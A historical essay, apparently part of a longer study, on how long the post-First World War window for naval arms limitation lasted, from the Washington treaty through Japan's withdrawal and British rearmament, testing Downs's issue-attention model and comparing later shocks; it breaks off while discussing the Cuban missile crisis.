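The treaty's ceilings on replacement capital ships set a tonnage ratio of 5:5:3 for Britain, the United States and Japan, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. Britain and the United States would not reach equality for some time, because Britain at first kept ships totalling 580,450 tons and the United States kept 500,650 tons. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

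The pause in building had exceptions. The United States could finish two battleships, and Britain could build two new ones, though each had to scrap older ships when the new ones were ready. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. France and Italy could start replacements from 1927. The countries abandoned the rest of their existing programmes.

Hughes had also proposed a ceiling for cruisers and other smaller warships, but the treaty did not limit their numbers. His plan allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, with separate ceilings for submarines. The British replied that their need for cruisers depended on the length of their trade routes, regardless of what other navies had, and France made a similar argument about its own empire. Most navies had plenty of small ships left over from the war,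 so leaving them out seemed a small concession to save the agreement, but it later shifted the competition to cruisers.

### How long each step took

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Armistice to Borah's resolution | 11 November 1918 to 14 December 1920 | 25 months |
| Resolution to Harding's announcement | 14 December 1920 to 10 July 1921 | 7 months |
| Announcement to opening of the conference | 10 July to 12 November 1921 | 4 months |
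| Opening to signature | 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922 | 86 days |
| Signature to completed ratification | 6 February 1922 to 17 August 1923 | 18 months |

The treaty was signed about 39 months after the armistice, but only 14 months after Borah's resolution and 7 months after Harding's announcement. If war weariness had been enough to produce a treaty, 1919 should have been the best year for one, because the losses were freshest and the leaders of the main powers were already together in Paris.

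War weariness still mattered. Hall puts it first among the unusual conditions that made the treaty possible, and the Hague conferences had failed without it. It seems to have worked like the "permissive mood" that Caspary found in later American polls, a lasting public willingness to support proposals when politicians made them. Money was another cause. Britain had already cut its naval budget from £157 million to £84 million in a year without any treaty, and its economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to The National Interest. The war had also raised doubts about battleships, because submarines had done great damage to trade while the main fleets fought only one large battle, at Jutland, which was inconclusive.

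It is harder to say how much depended on Borah personally. He acted about six weeks after the election that ended the League fight, when it was easier for anyone to try. Lloyd George might have called a conference in 1921 anyway. The British budget that March included money to start work on four battleships, partly to bargain with in future talks. But Harding was still resisting a conference that spring, and the campaign Borah had started forced him to change his position.

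The US Senate consented to the treaty on 29 March 1922, 51 days after it was signed, but the governments did not complete ratification until August 1923. They then had to disable most of the ships they were giving up within six months and finish scrapping them within eighteen, which put the final deadline in February 1925, more than six years after the armistice.

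## What ended naval limitation in the 1930s, fading memory or new threats?

The limits on the number of capital ships expired on 31 December 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty. Japan's naval leaders wanted equality with the United States, the Americans refused, and neither side needed the treaty badly enough to give way. Germany was rearming too, and Britain had begun to respond. Opposition to war was still strong in Britain in 1935. If restraint ended because people had forgotten the First World War, that opposition should have weakened before the new building began.

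### Japan's navy turns against the ratio

The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller warships, and Japan's government signed it over the objections of its naval staff. Opponents claimed the government had no right to overrule the navy on the size of the fleet. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the following year. The government won the fight over ratification, but in 1933, by Hall's account, the navy forced senior officers who had supported the treaty into early retirement. The Fleet Faction, which opposed the treaty limits, came to dominate the naval ministry. New regulations gave the chief of the naval staff full responsibility for the size and make-up of the fleet, so the cabinet could no longer overrule him.

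The faction's leader, Admiral Kato Kanji, had opposed the ratio since 1921, when he argued against it in Washington as an adviser to Kato Tomosaburo, the minister who accepted it. By 1933 Kato Kanji's side controlled the navy.

The army had meanwhile shown that a civilian cabinet could not restrain it. In September 1931 Japanese troops began seizing Manchuria, in north-east China, without the cabinet's approval, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. The conquest violated the Nine Power Treaty, in which the countries at the Washington conference had promised to respect China's independence, but it did not violate the naval treaty. American officials treated the two treaties separately. In a State Department telegram of December 1934, they argued against punishing Japan for leaving the naval treaty, which it had a legal right to do. The conquest still made a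 war with the United States or Britain easier to imagine, which strengthened the Japanese admirals' case for a larger fleet.

American shipbuilding gave them another argument. By the end of 1933 Japan was only 600 tons below its limit under the London treaty, while the United States was 157,280 tons below its own. Japan had therefore come close to equality by building what it was allowed, which made the ratio easier to accept. But President Franklin Roosevelt's government had funded 32 warships in July 1933, partly to create jobs, and in March 1934 Congress authorised another 102. These were all within the limits, but as the United States used up its allowance, Japan would fall back towards the inferior position it had accepted on paper, with almost no allowance left to respond.

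Japanese demands rose quickly. In December 1932, at the League's disarmament conference in Geneva, Japan asked for eight tons of battleships for every eleven that Britain and the United States each had. A year later Kato was calling in the Japanese press for full equality. Another senior admiral told the American naval attaché that if the next conference rejected Japan's demand, "we shall return home."

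In June 1934 every Japanese naval officer ranked captain or above signed a petition for Japan to leave the Washington treaty. They said they feared that younger officers might otherwise do something hastier. This was a serious warning, because naval officers had murdered a prime minister two years earlier. A Japanese captain sent to sound out the Americans told them that no delegate who accepted the existing ratio could return to Japan and live.

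### The last negotiations

Britain held separate talks with the Americans and the Japanese in London that autumn. The Japanese proposed a "common upper limit", a single maximum that every navy could build up to. Ideally, they also wanted to abolish battleships, aircraft carriers and heavy cruisers, which they classed as offensive weapons. The Americans wanted to cut all fleets by a fifth and keep the ratio or, failing that, to keep the existing levels, and they would accept no increase for Japan.

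British ministers tried to satisfy Japan's demand for equal status without letting it build an equal fleet. They offered to recognise every country's equal status if each declared a "voluntary" building programme, on the understanding that Japan's would roughly preserve the ratio. The Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, replied that his government could not accept equality in name while being obliged to stay inferior. The British next suggested that Japan could close the gap gradually, mostly after 1942, and kept this offer from the Americans. It came too late, because Japan's leaders had already decided in early September to leave the treaty.

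Hall thinks the British were seeking an agreement they could not get. The Americans believed they could outbuild Japan, preferred no treaty to one with a worse ratio, and were content for Japan to take the blame. The bargain of 1922 had depended on Japan's belief that it would lose a building race. By 1934 Japan's naval leaders were ready to risk one, and so was the United States.

On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty after 31 December 1936, the earliest date the terms allowed. *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German record of treaties, reprinted the text. The accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Japan found the ratio system inadmissible but had no intention of "naval aggrandisement". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but all of them had refused. Secretary of State Hull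 responded in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* (1934) that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty, though he regretted the decision. The Spectator's *The Naval Treaty Denounced* (1934) described Japan's claim to be serving peace as close to hypocrisy, but also observed that everyone had seen the decision coming. According to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past, the news caused "great rejoicings" in Japan, and the naval authorities sent it by wireless to their squadrons.

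The five powers met again in London on 9 December 1935. Japan repeated its demand for a common upper limit, nobody else accepted it, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegation withdrew. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March. It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required the signatories to exchange building plans, but it did not limit the number of ships. A signatory could also exceed the limits if an outside power did so first. Italy, under League sanctions for invading Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), refused to sign.

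The US Senate approved the Second London Naval Treaty in May 1936 after two hours of listless debate. After the excitement of Borah's campaign in 1921, the listlessness is one sign of the boredom that Downs described. But the treaty also gave senators little to argue about. Hall judges that the agreements of these years let their signatories do what they wanted and forbade only what they would not or could not have done anyway.

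### The Anglo-German Naval Agreement

While the old treaties were lapsing, Britain signed a new one with Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German fleet to 108,000 tons. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the treaty banned. He also wanted a navy 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, or about 400,000 tons. British officials had hoped to hold Germany to 178,000 tons until 1942 and wanted to discuss building programmes before discussing any ratio.

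Talks opened in London on 4 June 1935. The German delegate, Joachim von Ribbentrop, immediately demanded that Britain recognise the 35 per cent figure before he would discuss anything else. Sir John Simon, the foreign secretary, was furious, but over lunch his chief naval negotiator and a British admiral decided they had no choice but to accept. The cabinet agreed the next day, the Germans heard on 6 June, and the two governments signed on 18 June.

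The Admiralty accepted because it expected Germany to build a fleet 35 per cent of the size of Britain's with or without permission, and thought that a refusal might encourage Hitler to ask for more. Britain's fleet would also still be slightly larger than the German and Japanese fleets combined. Japan's was then 64 per cent of the size of Britain's, so the two together would come to 99 per cent. But that small margin depended on Japan keeping to the same ratio, and Japan had announced six months earlier that it would not.

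Britain got little in return. Two weeks later the Germans said they would reach the full 35 per cent by 1942, and called this the slowest programme they would consider. They launched the first of twelve new submarines before the talks ended. The agreement also broke the common front against Germany that Britain, France and Italy had formed in April, and the angry French refused to discuss naval limits for about six months.

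Whether the Anglo-German Naval Agreement counts as restraint is debatable, since it let Germany build nearly four times what Versailles allowed. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, a study of the lobbies for naval and air power, explains that disarmament in this period could include agreed increases, because what mattered was the agreement to control weapons. Hall sees an accidental benefit in the known target for the German navy, which gave Britain less reason to divert money from aircraft to extra battleships. Either way, Britain still wanted limits in 1935, badly enough to accept poor ones from a government that was openly breaking its treaties.

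### From the Ten Year Rule to rearmament

Britain had to drop the Ten Year Rule before it rearmed. Lloyd George had justified the rule in August 1919 by arguing that the government had to pay pensions and debt interest and could not sensibly cut education, so large savings could come only from armaments. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, this interest cost over £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, up from about £20 million in 1913.

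The Ten Year Rule had little effect on the services' plans before 1924. It became stricter in 1928, when Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded the government's defence planning committee to make it roll forward. The ten years, which would have run out in 1929 under the original wording, now restarted every day until someone cancelled the rule, so the services always had to plan as if the next war were at least ten years away.

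Japan's actions in China led the British government to reconsider the Ten Year Rule. Neville Chamberlain, by then chancellor, wanted to keep it. He described it as a working hypothesis rather than a prophecy, which relieved the service chiefs of preparing for dangers that were remote or that the country could not afford to meet. His description suggests that the rule rested partly on what Britain could afford, not only on how likely war was. The Foreign Office sided with the armed services, and the cabinet cancelled the rule on 23 March 1932. It added that the decision "must not be taken to justify an expanding expenditure" without regard to the economic situation.

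In November 1933, a month after Germany walked out of the Geneva conference and the League, the government set up the Defence Requirements Sub-Committee to list the worst gaps in Britain's defences. Its members were the three service chiefs, the top officials of the Treasury and Foreign Office, and the cabinet secretary. Hall calls this the beginning of British rearmament. Miller, in *Towards Rearmament, 1934–1935*, disagrees, at least about planning, because other committees had been studying industrial shortages since 1931. The committee reported in February 1934, but years passed before its warnings produced large sums:

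| Date | Warning or decision | Money |
|---|---|---|
| March 1932 | Cabinet cancels the Ten Year Rule | The budgets sent to Parliament in April cut service spending to its interwar low |
| February 1934 | Defence Requirements Sub-Committee reports | Total service spending reaches £113.9 million in 1934–35 |
| March 1935 | Defence White Paper announces that disarmament by example has failed | Equipment spending rises from £42.6 million to £60.7 million in 1935–36 |
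| March 1936 | Another White Paper includes the navy's full building programme | Equipment spending reaches £104.2 million in 1936–37 |
| 1937 | Government launches a £400 million defence loan | Total service spending reaches £262 million in 1937–38 |
| 1938 | Crises over Austria and Czechoslovakia | Total service spending reaches £382.5 million in 1938–39 |

British defence spending rose from 2.8 to 7.7 per cent of national income between 1934–35 and 1938–39, according to Engelsberg Ideas. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of Britain's official history of war production, shows that yearly spending on naval equipment roughly quadrupled between 1933–34 and 1938–39, from £20.9 million to £82.9 million. Spending on air force equipment rose nearly twelvefold, from £9.4 million to £109.9 million. Most of the extra equipment spending therefore went to weapons that the naval treaties had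 never covered.

### Why the money came so late

Money was the most persistent obstacle. Britain was still recovering from the depression, and most officials believed that government extravagance had made it worse. In June 1934 Chamberlain told his colleagues that the services' proposals could not be carried out. He wanted to cut the navy's five-year spending on repairs and improvements from £21.1 million to £13 million, and on new ships from £67 million to £55.5 million. Because the navy was already committed to finishing other ships, his cuts would have left no money for new ones in the first two years.

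The Admiralty responded by withdrawing its whole building programme for a year. It expected the Japanese to be so unreasonable in the coming talks that the cabinet would then approve everything. It even gave up the £13 million it could have had for its most urgent needs, a decision Hall finds incomprehensible. The plan worked in March 1936, when the cabinet approved seven battleships, four aircraft carriers and twenty cruisers. But the approval came after a delay of nearly two years, part of which the navy had chosen.

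Ministers and officials also disagreed about which country was the greater threat. The service chiefs put Japan first, while the heads of the Foreign Office and the Treasury thought Germany more dangerous in the long run. Britain would need aircraft to counter Germany but ships to counter Japan. Chamberlain spent much of 1934 seeking a pact with Japan that would make the ships unnecessary, and each round of diplomacy gave the government another reason to delay building them.

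Hope for a disarmament treaty had a similar effect. In February 1934 the air secretary asked for only two new squadrons for home defence, plus money to form two others that existed just on paper. The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935) records that he was gravely worried about the growth of other air forces, but thought larger measures inadvisable while the outcome of the Geneva talks was undecided. He also mentioned that training crews and building airfields would take years.

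Even after 1935 the government was not preparing for war as it did later. *Early Replacement* describes the first air programmes as a display meant to impress Hitler and reassure voters, with many front-line aircraft and few reserves. Better aircraft, such as the Spitfire, were still in development, so the air force did not want to fill its squadrons with models that would soon be obsolete. Ministers also told industry to put ordinary business first. They repeated that instruction as late as autumn 1937 and began to reconsider it only in March 1938.

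### East Fulham

Anti-war feeling may also have caused delay, and it is the best test of whether the memory of the war had faded. The most famous evidence is the by-election in East Fulham, London, on 25 October 1933, eleven days after Germany left the Geneva conference. Labour's John Wilmot, who campaigned for disarmament and the League, won by 4,840 votes in a seat the Conservatives had held with a majority of 14,521. His opponent had called for stronger armed forces.

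Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, took the result as a verdict on rearmament. As prime minister in November 1936, he told the House of Commons that his side had lost the seat "on no issue but the pacifist". (He also remembered the margin as about 7,000 votes.)

Historians have disputed this. Wilmot also campaigned on housing, unemployment and the means test, an unpopular check on the household income of people claiming relief. The Conservatives were defending a majority from the landslide of 1931, which they were unlikely to repeat anywhere. Hall notes that the government lost several more by-elections by large margins in the winter of 1934–35. Other historians still think the peace issue played a real part in the result, since Wilmot made so much of it and the news from Geneva was recent. The votes alone cannot settle the argument, because they show only which candidate one constituency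 preferred, and no pollster asked voters why.

Press reaction to the government's next move does not suggest that the country was united against rearmament. In November 1933 ministers announced that Britain could not accept permanent inferiority in the air, and 74 per cent of London and provincial newspapers approved, according to the air secretary's memorandum. Newspapers did not necessarily reflect voters' views, but the air secretary was more worried that people outside "pacifist quarters" would criticise the government for doing too little than for doing too much.

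### The Peace Ballot

The League of Nations Union, a large pressure group, organised the Peace Ballot to ask people directly about war and peace. Volunteers took the questions door to door between autumn 1934 and June 1935, and about 11.6 million people answered, more than a third of British adults. Over nine in ten wanted Britain to stay in the League, and nearly as many wanted all countries to reduce their armaments by agreement. If one country attacked another, 87 per cent wanted the rest to stop it with economic measures. A smaller majority, 59 per cent, supported military measures if necessary, while 20 per cent opposed them and the others gave no clear answer.

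The ballot measured support for the League and for agreed limits, and it showed that a very large number of people were willing to take part. Respondents were not a random sample, and supporters of the League, who ran it, were probably more likely to fill it in. The ballot also did not ask whether Britain should rearm if other countries refused to disarm, which was the question the cabinet faced.

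Historians disagree about how pacifist this public was. Hall writes that the "pacifist Left" gained tremendous support for the ballot, and thinks peace campaigners contradicted themselves by wanting both collective security and fewer weapons. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* separates people who rejected all use of force from the larger group who hated war but would accept military action in some cases. It cites the historian Helen McCarthy's finding that only a small minority rejected force entirely. The ballot answers on military measures fit her view better, although endorsing such measures to a canvasser was easier than paying for a fleet or serving in it.

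The dates don't fit the fading-memory explanation well. The cabinet approved a larger air force in July 1934, before the ballot began. The White Paper of March 1935 appeared while volunteers were still collecting answers. The organisers announced the final results in late June, nine days after Britain signed the naval agreement with Germany. Millions of people were taking part in a peace campaign as rearmament began, so boredom with the subject can hardly have caused it.

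The ballot does not prove that the memory of 1914 to 1918 was as strong as ever, because it cannot distinguish lasting memory from new alarm. Many people in 1935 feared that bombers would destroy their cities in the next war, and that fear may have revived a fading interest. Downs allowed for issues to come back in this way.

The evidence of fading is better among the people who cared most about the navy. The Navy League, which had campaigned for British sea power since the 1890s, praised the Washington treaty and lost five senior committee members over it. By 1924, about two years later, it was campaigning for naval supremacy again, after a Labour government had stopped work on the Singapore naval base. But the limits on capital ships held for another twelve years, so the League's reversal was not enough to end them.

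Fading memory hardly explains what happened in Japan. The country had fought only at the edges of the First World War, so its public had no great horror of war for the Fleet Faction to wait out.

### Did anti-war feeling delay a response that was needed?

If the British public still hated war in 1935, that feeling may have restrained Britain's government rather than those of Japan and Germany, which were preparing to expand. Britain kept its military spending low, and anti-war feeling gave ministers a reason not to ask for more. In a 1936 speech, Baldwin said that a campaign for rearmament in 1933 or 1934 would have made electoral defeat certain. His critics took this as a confession that he had put his party before the country's safety, while his defenders think he was describing a real limit on what a democracy would accept at the time.

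Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament policy, partly supports the defenders. He argues that appeasement, the policy of avoiding war by making concessions, came from a national attitude, and that Baldwin and Chamberlain "swam with a very strong tide" instead of imposing their views on an unwilling country. He leaves open whether they could or should have resisted that attitude. He also finds that the service chiefs largely supported the policy, so voters were not the only constraint on the government.

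Because of the delay, only six of the 26 fighter squadrons available for home defence had the most modern aircraft during the Munich crisis of September 1938. A year later, 26 of 39 squadrons had modern fighters. *Early Replacement* concludes that Britain spent too little before the war either to deter Germany or to prepare itself fully. The Treasury, however, argued that Britain could win only a long war and would lose its chance if it exhausted its finances first. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* rejects the idea that Britain had disarmed alone, since the country could still claim to be the most powerful of the great powers.

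Anti-war feeling seems to have influenced what ministers said and which weapons they chose more than how much they spent. In 1934 Baldwin thought Parliament and the public were mainly worried about the German air force, so he proposed to expand the RAF quickly and spread the other programmes over a longer period. Sir Samuel Hoare, another minister, thought aircraft would be easier to sell to the public than ships. In November 1935 Baldwin's government won a general election while promising to support the League and repair Britain's defences. Yet the Treasury kept rationing the services' money until the autumn of 1938, and for parts of the army until 1939 or later. Fear of the voters might explain some of the caution before the election, but it is a poor explanation for three more years of financial limits.

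## How long was the interwar window, and does Downs's model explain it?

The interwar window lasted between three and eighteen years, depending on which event counts as its end. Governments agreed on major new naval limits as late as 1930, more than eleven years after the armistice, and the limits on fleet size stayed in force for over six years after that. Downs's model explains only part of this, because public pressure for limits in Britain and the United States did not peak until 1930.

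### Five possible end dates

Each count in the table starts at the armistice of 11 November 1918.

| End of the window | Date | Years from the armistice | Reason for choosing it | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington treaty | 6 February 1922 | 3.2 | The powers agreed on their first limits | Negotiation |
| Failure of the Geneva conference | 4 August 1927 | 8.7 | The powers tried to extend the limits and could not | Negotiation |
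| London treaty | 22 April 1930 | 11.4 | No later treaty set major new limits on the three largest fleets | Negotiation |
| Japan's notice of withdrawal | 29 December 1934 | 16.1 | A major naval power formally rejected the limits | Treaty |
| Lapse of the limits | 31 December 1936 | 18.1 | The limits on fleet size no longer bound anyone | Treaty |

The 1922 date shows only how long the powers took to reach an agreement. They may have stayed willing to make one for longer, so three years is a minimum. At the time, the Geneva date looked more like the end of the window. The United States, Britain and Japan met there to limit cruisers and other smaller warships, but the British and Americans could not agree. Hall writes that by 1929 those two countries were on the brink of a race to build cruisers.

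A year later they signed the London treaty with Japan. It limited cruisers, extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and required the three countries to give up nine more capital ships. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of American naval arms control after 1922, argues that the failure at Geneva helped prepare the way for this agreement. 1930 is therefore a better end date for the post-shock window in the strict sense than 1927, which was an interruption. On this dating, the window lasted about eleven years, with at least two long gaps, during the League fight and after Geneva. The dating assumes that the war still influenced the 1930 treaty. Hall offers some support for this, tracing the peace campaigns in Britain and the United States to revulsion at the slaughter as well as at the cost of peacetime forces.

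The last two dates concern how long the treaty limits lasted, which strictly should not be measured from the armistice. The Washington limits took effect in August 1923 and lasted a little over thirteen years. Japan held back for less time than that. Its building programmes of 1931 and 1934 included many ships timed for completion in 1937, as soon as the limits ended. Some cruisers its navy had declared at 10,000 tons reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more.

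The start date is also debatable. If the window opened only with Borah's resolution in December 1920, every figure in the table would fall by 25 months.

Nobody can date the end of public attention in the same way, because regular opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s. The nearest substitute is Hall's judgement that pressure for disarmament peaked in Britain and the United States in 1930, when it was already weakening in France, Italy and Japan.

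### Does a world war meet Downs's conditions?

In Britain and France, the First World War affected far more than 15 per cent of the population, so it did not meet Downs's condition that a minority does most of the suffering. The United States and Japan fit the condition better. By Hall's account, the French lost interest before the Americans, the opposite of what we would expect if this condition decided how long attention lasted. One likely reason is that the war left the French afraid of another German invasion, and a public with that fear may want more weapons and be less willing to accept limits.

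Downs's condition about who benefits from the problem fits only some countries. Shipyards, armour makers and admirals gained from naval building, but they were in a weak position in Britain and the United States. As orders dwindled in the 1920s, some British shipbuilders closed and others turned to merchant ships. Vickers-Armstrong became the only supplier of naval guns and armour. American builders had mostly switched to warships just for the war and were glad to switch back. The limits also saved taxpayers money. In Japan, the navy and its nationalist allies behaved like the powerful minority in Downs's model, though they resented the loss of national status at least as much as the loss of ships.

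Downs's remaining condition is that the problem is not exciting, or has stopped being so. Preventing the next war is mostly unexciting, even though war itself is exciting. The scrapping of dozens of battleships made a good news story in 1921, but the later talks were about cruiser tonnages and gun sizes, and Fanning notes that even politicians often failed to understand the naval arguments. Attention should therefore have fallen quickly. If it did among the general public, organised groups made up for it, chiefly the churches in the United States and the League of Nations Union in Britain. These groups resemble the small, persistent audience that produces the long tail in modern measurements of attention.

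### Decline without a new threat

If Downs's model applies, willingness to accept limits should fall even without a new danger. The best period for testing this is before Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931, because the naval powers did not yet expect a major war.

In some countries, willingness to accept naval limits did fall. At Washington, France and Japan had both accepted smaller fleets than they wanted. By 1930, according to Hall, public opinion in both countries would no longer allow such concessions. He blames national rivalries that had revived during the 1920s rather than boredom. France would not grant Italy an equal fleet, and Japanese nationalists still resented the ratio. In Italy, a dictatorship that controlled the press had replaced the elected government of 1921, so fading public interest is hard to separate from the government's wishes.

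The order of the results also doesn't fit a steady decline, which should produce successes early and failures late. The powers achieved nothing in 1919 and 1920, signed a treaty in 1922, failed in 1927, signed another in London in 1930 and then failed to renew the limits in 1935 and 1936. The London treaty came after a failure, and no new war had renewed the public's alarm.

The stage in which people discover the cost also fits badly, because limiting navies was cheaper than building without limits. In 1930, as the Depression began, governments were looking for spending to cut, which helped the London negotiations. Fanning finds that more and more countries lost interest in disarmament as the Depression deepened. The Depression may have crowded out disarmament, as new problems crowd out old ones in Downs's model. But it also changed the economic argument, because Roosevelt came to see building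 warships as a way to create jobs.

In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May gives the economy an even larger role. He argues that all the agreements of the 1920s depended on "the great storage battery of the North American economy" and collapsed when it ran down. If he is right, the length of the window depended largely on when the economy crashed, which had little to do with anyone's memory of the war.

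Downs was more successful in predicting that something would outlast the surge of interest. He had government programmes in mind, but here it was a few officials who lasted. Robert Craigie of the British Foreign Office worked on relations with the United States from 1923 to 1937 and handled nearly all the daily correspondence on naval limits. In the United States, a 1934 report to the navy's General Board complained that a "closely knitted clique" around the diplomats Hugh Gibson and Hugh Wilson had run arms limitation for about ten years. Much as engineers and scientists kept earthquake safety on the American agenda between earthquakes, these officials kept negotiations going after Geneva, but they had no comparable influence over the Japanese navy.

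### Domestic politics and leadership

Historians have proposed other explanations that do not depend on public attention. Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* (1976) explains the Washington treaty largely through each country's domestic politics. May's foreword groups Dingman with Thomas Buckley, another historian of the conference, because both emphasised how much domestic politics shaped government policy. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute, new international conditions and doubts about battleships made statesmen willing to consider limits, but the statesmen sent negotiators to Washington for political advantage at home.

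Harding was in a contest with the Senate, and Japan's prime minister, Hara Kei, hoped an agreement would bring his cabinet closer to the navy and reduce the army's power to interfere in diplomacy, according to Fanning. An assassin killed Hara eight days before the conference opened, but Japan still signed the treaty, so the outcome did not depend on him alone.

On this explanation, a window stays open only while leaders gain from restraint and are strong enough at home to deliver it, so it could close after one election and reopen after the next. This explanation fits the recovery between 1927 and 1930 better than Downs's model does. Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald became British prime minister that June, leading a minority Labour government that needed a success in foreign policy. Hall thinks trust between the two men made the London treaty possible.

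Dingman's account is weaker at explaining why leaders in several countries found limits useful at the same time in 1921. The war is an obvious common cause, since it had left most of those countries with debts, tired voters and doubts about battleships. It therefore helps to explain why governments had an opportunity to set limits, and Dingman's account may explain when they used it.

### Gaps in the system

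Hall argues that the breakdown showed the naval system was vulnerable because it did not cover every region or type of ship. Under the Washington treaty, competition moved from battleships to treaty cruisers. The London treaty limited cruisers, but France and Italy did not accept its limits on smaller warships. Germany and the Soviet Union remained outside the system until it was already breaking down.

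These gaps mattered because each navy affected others. In Hall's example, the Soviet navy threatened the German one, the German navy threatened the French, and the French threatened the British. Britain also had to compare its fleet with those of the United States and Japan, so new ships in the Baltic could eventually weaken an agreement about the Pacific. In 1922 the navies outside the treaty were too small to matter, but this was less true by 1930, and Germany's rearmament later made the problem much worse.

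A window of this kind should last until a country or weapon outside the agreement becomes important. A broader treaty might therefore have lasted longer, but it would have been harder to negotiate. Hall thinks that setting a ratio for every coastal state would have been enormously difficult. Britain brought more countries into a naval agreement in the late 1930s, but only because the terms required so little of them.

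The gaps explain Britain's troubles in Europe better than they explain Japan's departure. Japan had accepted limits on all its main types of warship, and it left because it rejected the ratio. Hall himself calls the ratio "a disastrous mistake". It offended the Japanese but still left Japan the stronger power near its own coast, because the treaty also restricted new American and British bases in the Pacific.

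### Political settlement

*Sunken Treaties* (Goldman 1994) distinguishes two strategies of arms control. One combines limits on weapons with an effort to resolve the political conflict behind them, and the other sets only technical limits. The Washington conference fits the first because it also dealt with the political disputes over China and the Pacific. The conferences of 1927 and 1930 were mainly about ships.

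Goldman's distinction implies that limits should last about as long as the political settlement that supports them. The dates fit reasonably well. Japan broke the settlement over China in September 1931 and gave notice to leave the naval treaty a little over three years later. Britain and the United States, whose political relations were improving, did not return to building warships against each other. The London treaty of 1930 fits less well, because it extended the limits without any new settlement in Asia, although the 1922 settlement was still in place.

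Hall also points out that the settlement helped Japan to break it, because without strong bases nearby, neither Britain nor the United States could easily challenge Japan in China. Even so, the change in political relations seems to explain the end of the limits better than public boredom or the gaps in the system. Domestic politics explains more about when the treaties were signed than about why the limits ended.

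### The limits of a single case

The naval conferences of 1921, 1927, 1930 and 1935 are not four independent tests of these explanations, because they involved the same main countries and some of the same officials, and each began with the results of the one before. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, attributes the Washington treaty to several factors acting together. One case cannot show which factors were necessary, or whether the treaty would have been signed in 1922 without war debts, Borah or doubts about the battleship.

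The end dates also depend on hindsight. In the autumn of 1927, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the window had closed in August, but would have had to revise that view in 1930. May describes how the lessons people drew from the Washington conference changed with their circumstances. In the 1920s they treated it as proof that bold risks could advance disarmament, but by the 1930s many called it wishful thinking. Early in the Cold War, sceptics used it to argue for strict enforcement. Someone who already considers the conference a success or a failure may choose the end date that fits that judgement.

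There is also no record of what the powers would have built without the treaties. For years Britain and the United States had fewer cruisers and other small warships than the London treaty allowed. Hall thinks that MacDonald and Hoover might have kept their navies at about the same size anyway, though the rivalry after Geneva makes him less sure. The effect on capital ships is clearer, because the navies had to scrap ships and stop building them. But Hall also considers the battleship effectively obsolete by then, although few admirals admitted it. If he is right, governments may have kept to the limits longer than they would have with a weapon they still needed.

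## How long did windows last after other shocks?

Governments adopted two binding treaties five months after the Chernobyl accident and signed two agreements within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. After the financial crisis of 2008, the main American reform took 22 months. No binding international limit followed Hiroshima or Fukushima. The naval treaty of 1922 took longer, at 39 months, but it required navies to scrap ships they had already paid for, while the quickest of the later agreements required much less of the governments that signed them.

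### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two of its leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had argued in September 1944 for international control of atomic energy. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. After that, they thought, only international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks could provide security. But nobody had drafted such an agreement, and no international body existed to negotiate one.

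The United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Acheson, 1946) went to the American government on 17 March, less than eight months after Hiroshima and ten weeks after the government had appointed Acheson's committee. It proposed that an international agency control the dangerous stages of producing atomic energy. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan, added that no country could veto the punishment of a violation. He took it to the commission on 14 June, ten months after Hiroshima.

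Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes a shift in the Soviet position that autumn. A scientific adviser warned that the delegation appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for inspection bodies under the Security Council, where he had a veto. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. A US Department of Energy history calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

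A window probably never opened in Moscow. In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. He added that Stalin did not expect Truman to give up his bombs either. The First World War had made some people doubt that battleships were worth their cost, but Hiroshima showed that the atomic bomb worked. A shock of that kind can make a weapon both more frightening to the public and more attractive to a rival government.

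### The missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis ended on 28 October. One lesson was that the two leaders had no fast, reliable way to reach each other. Both governments had already proposed a remedy.

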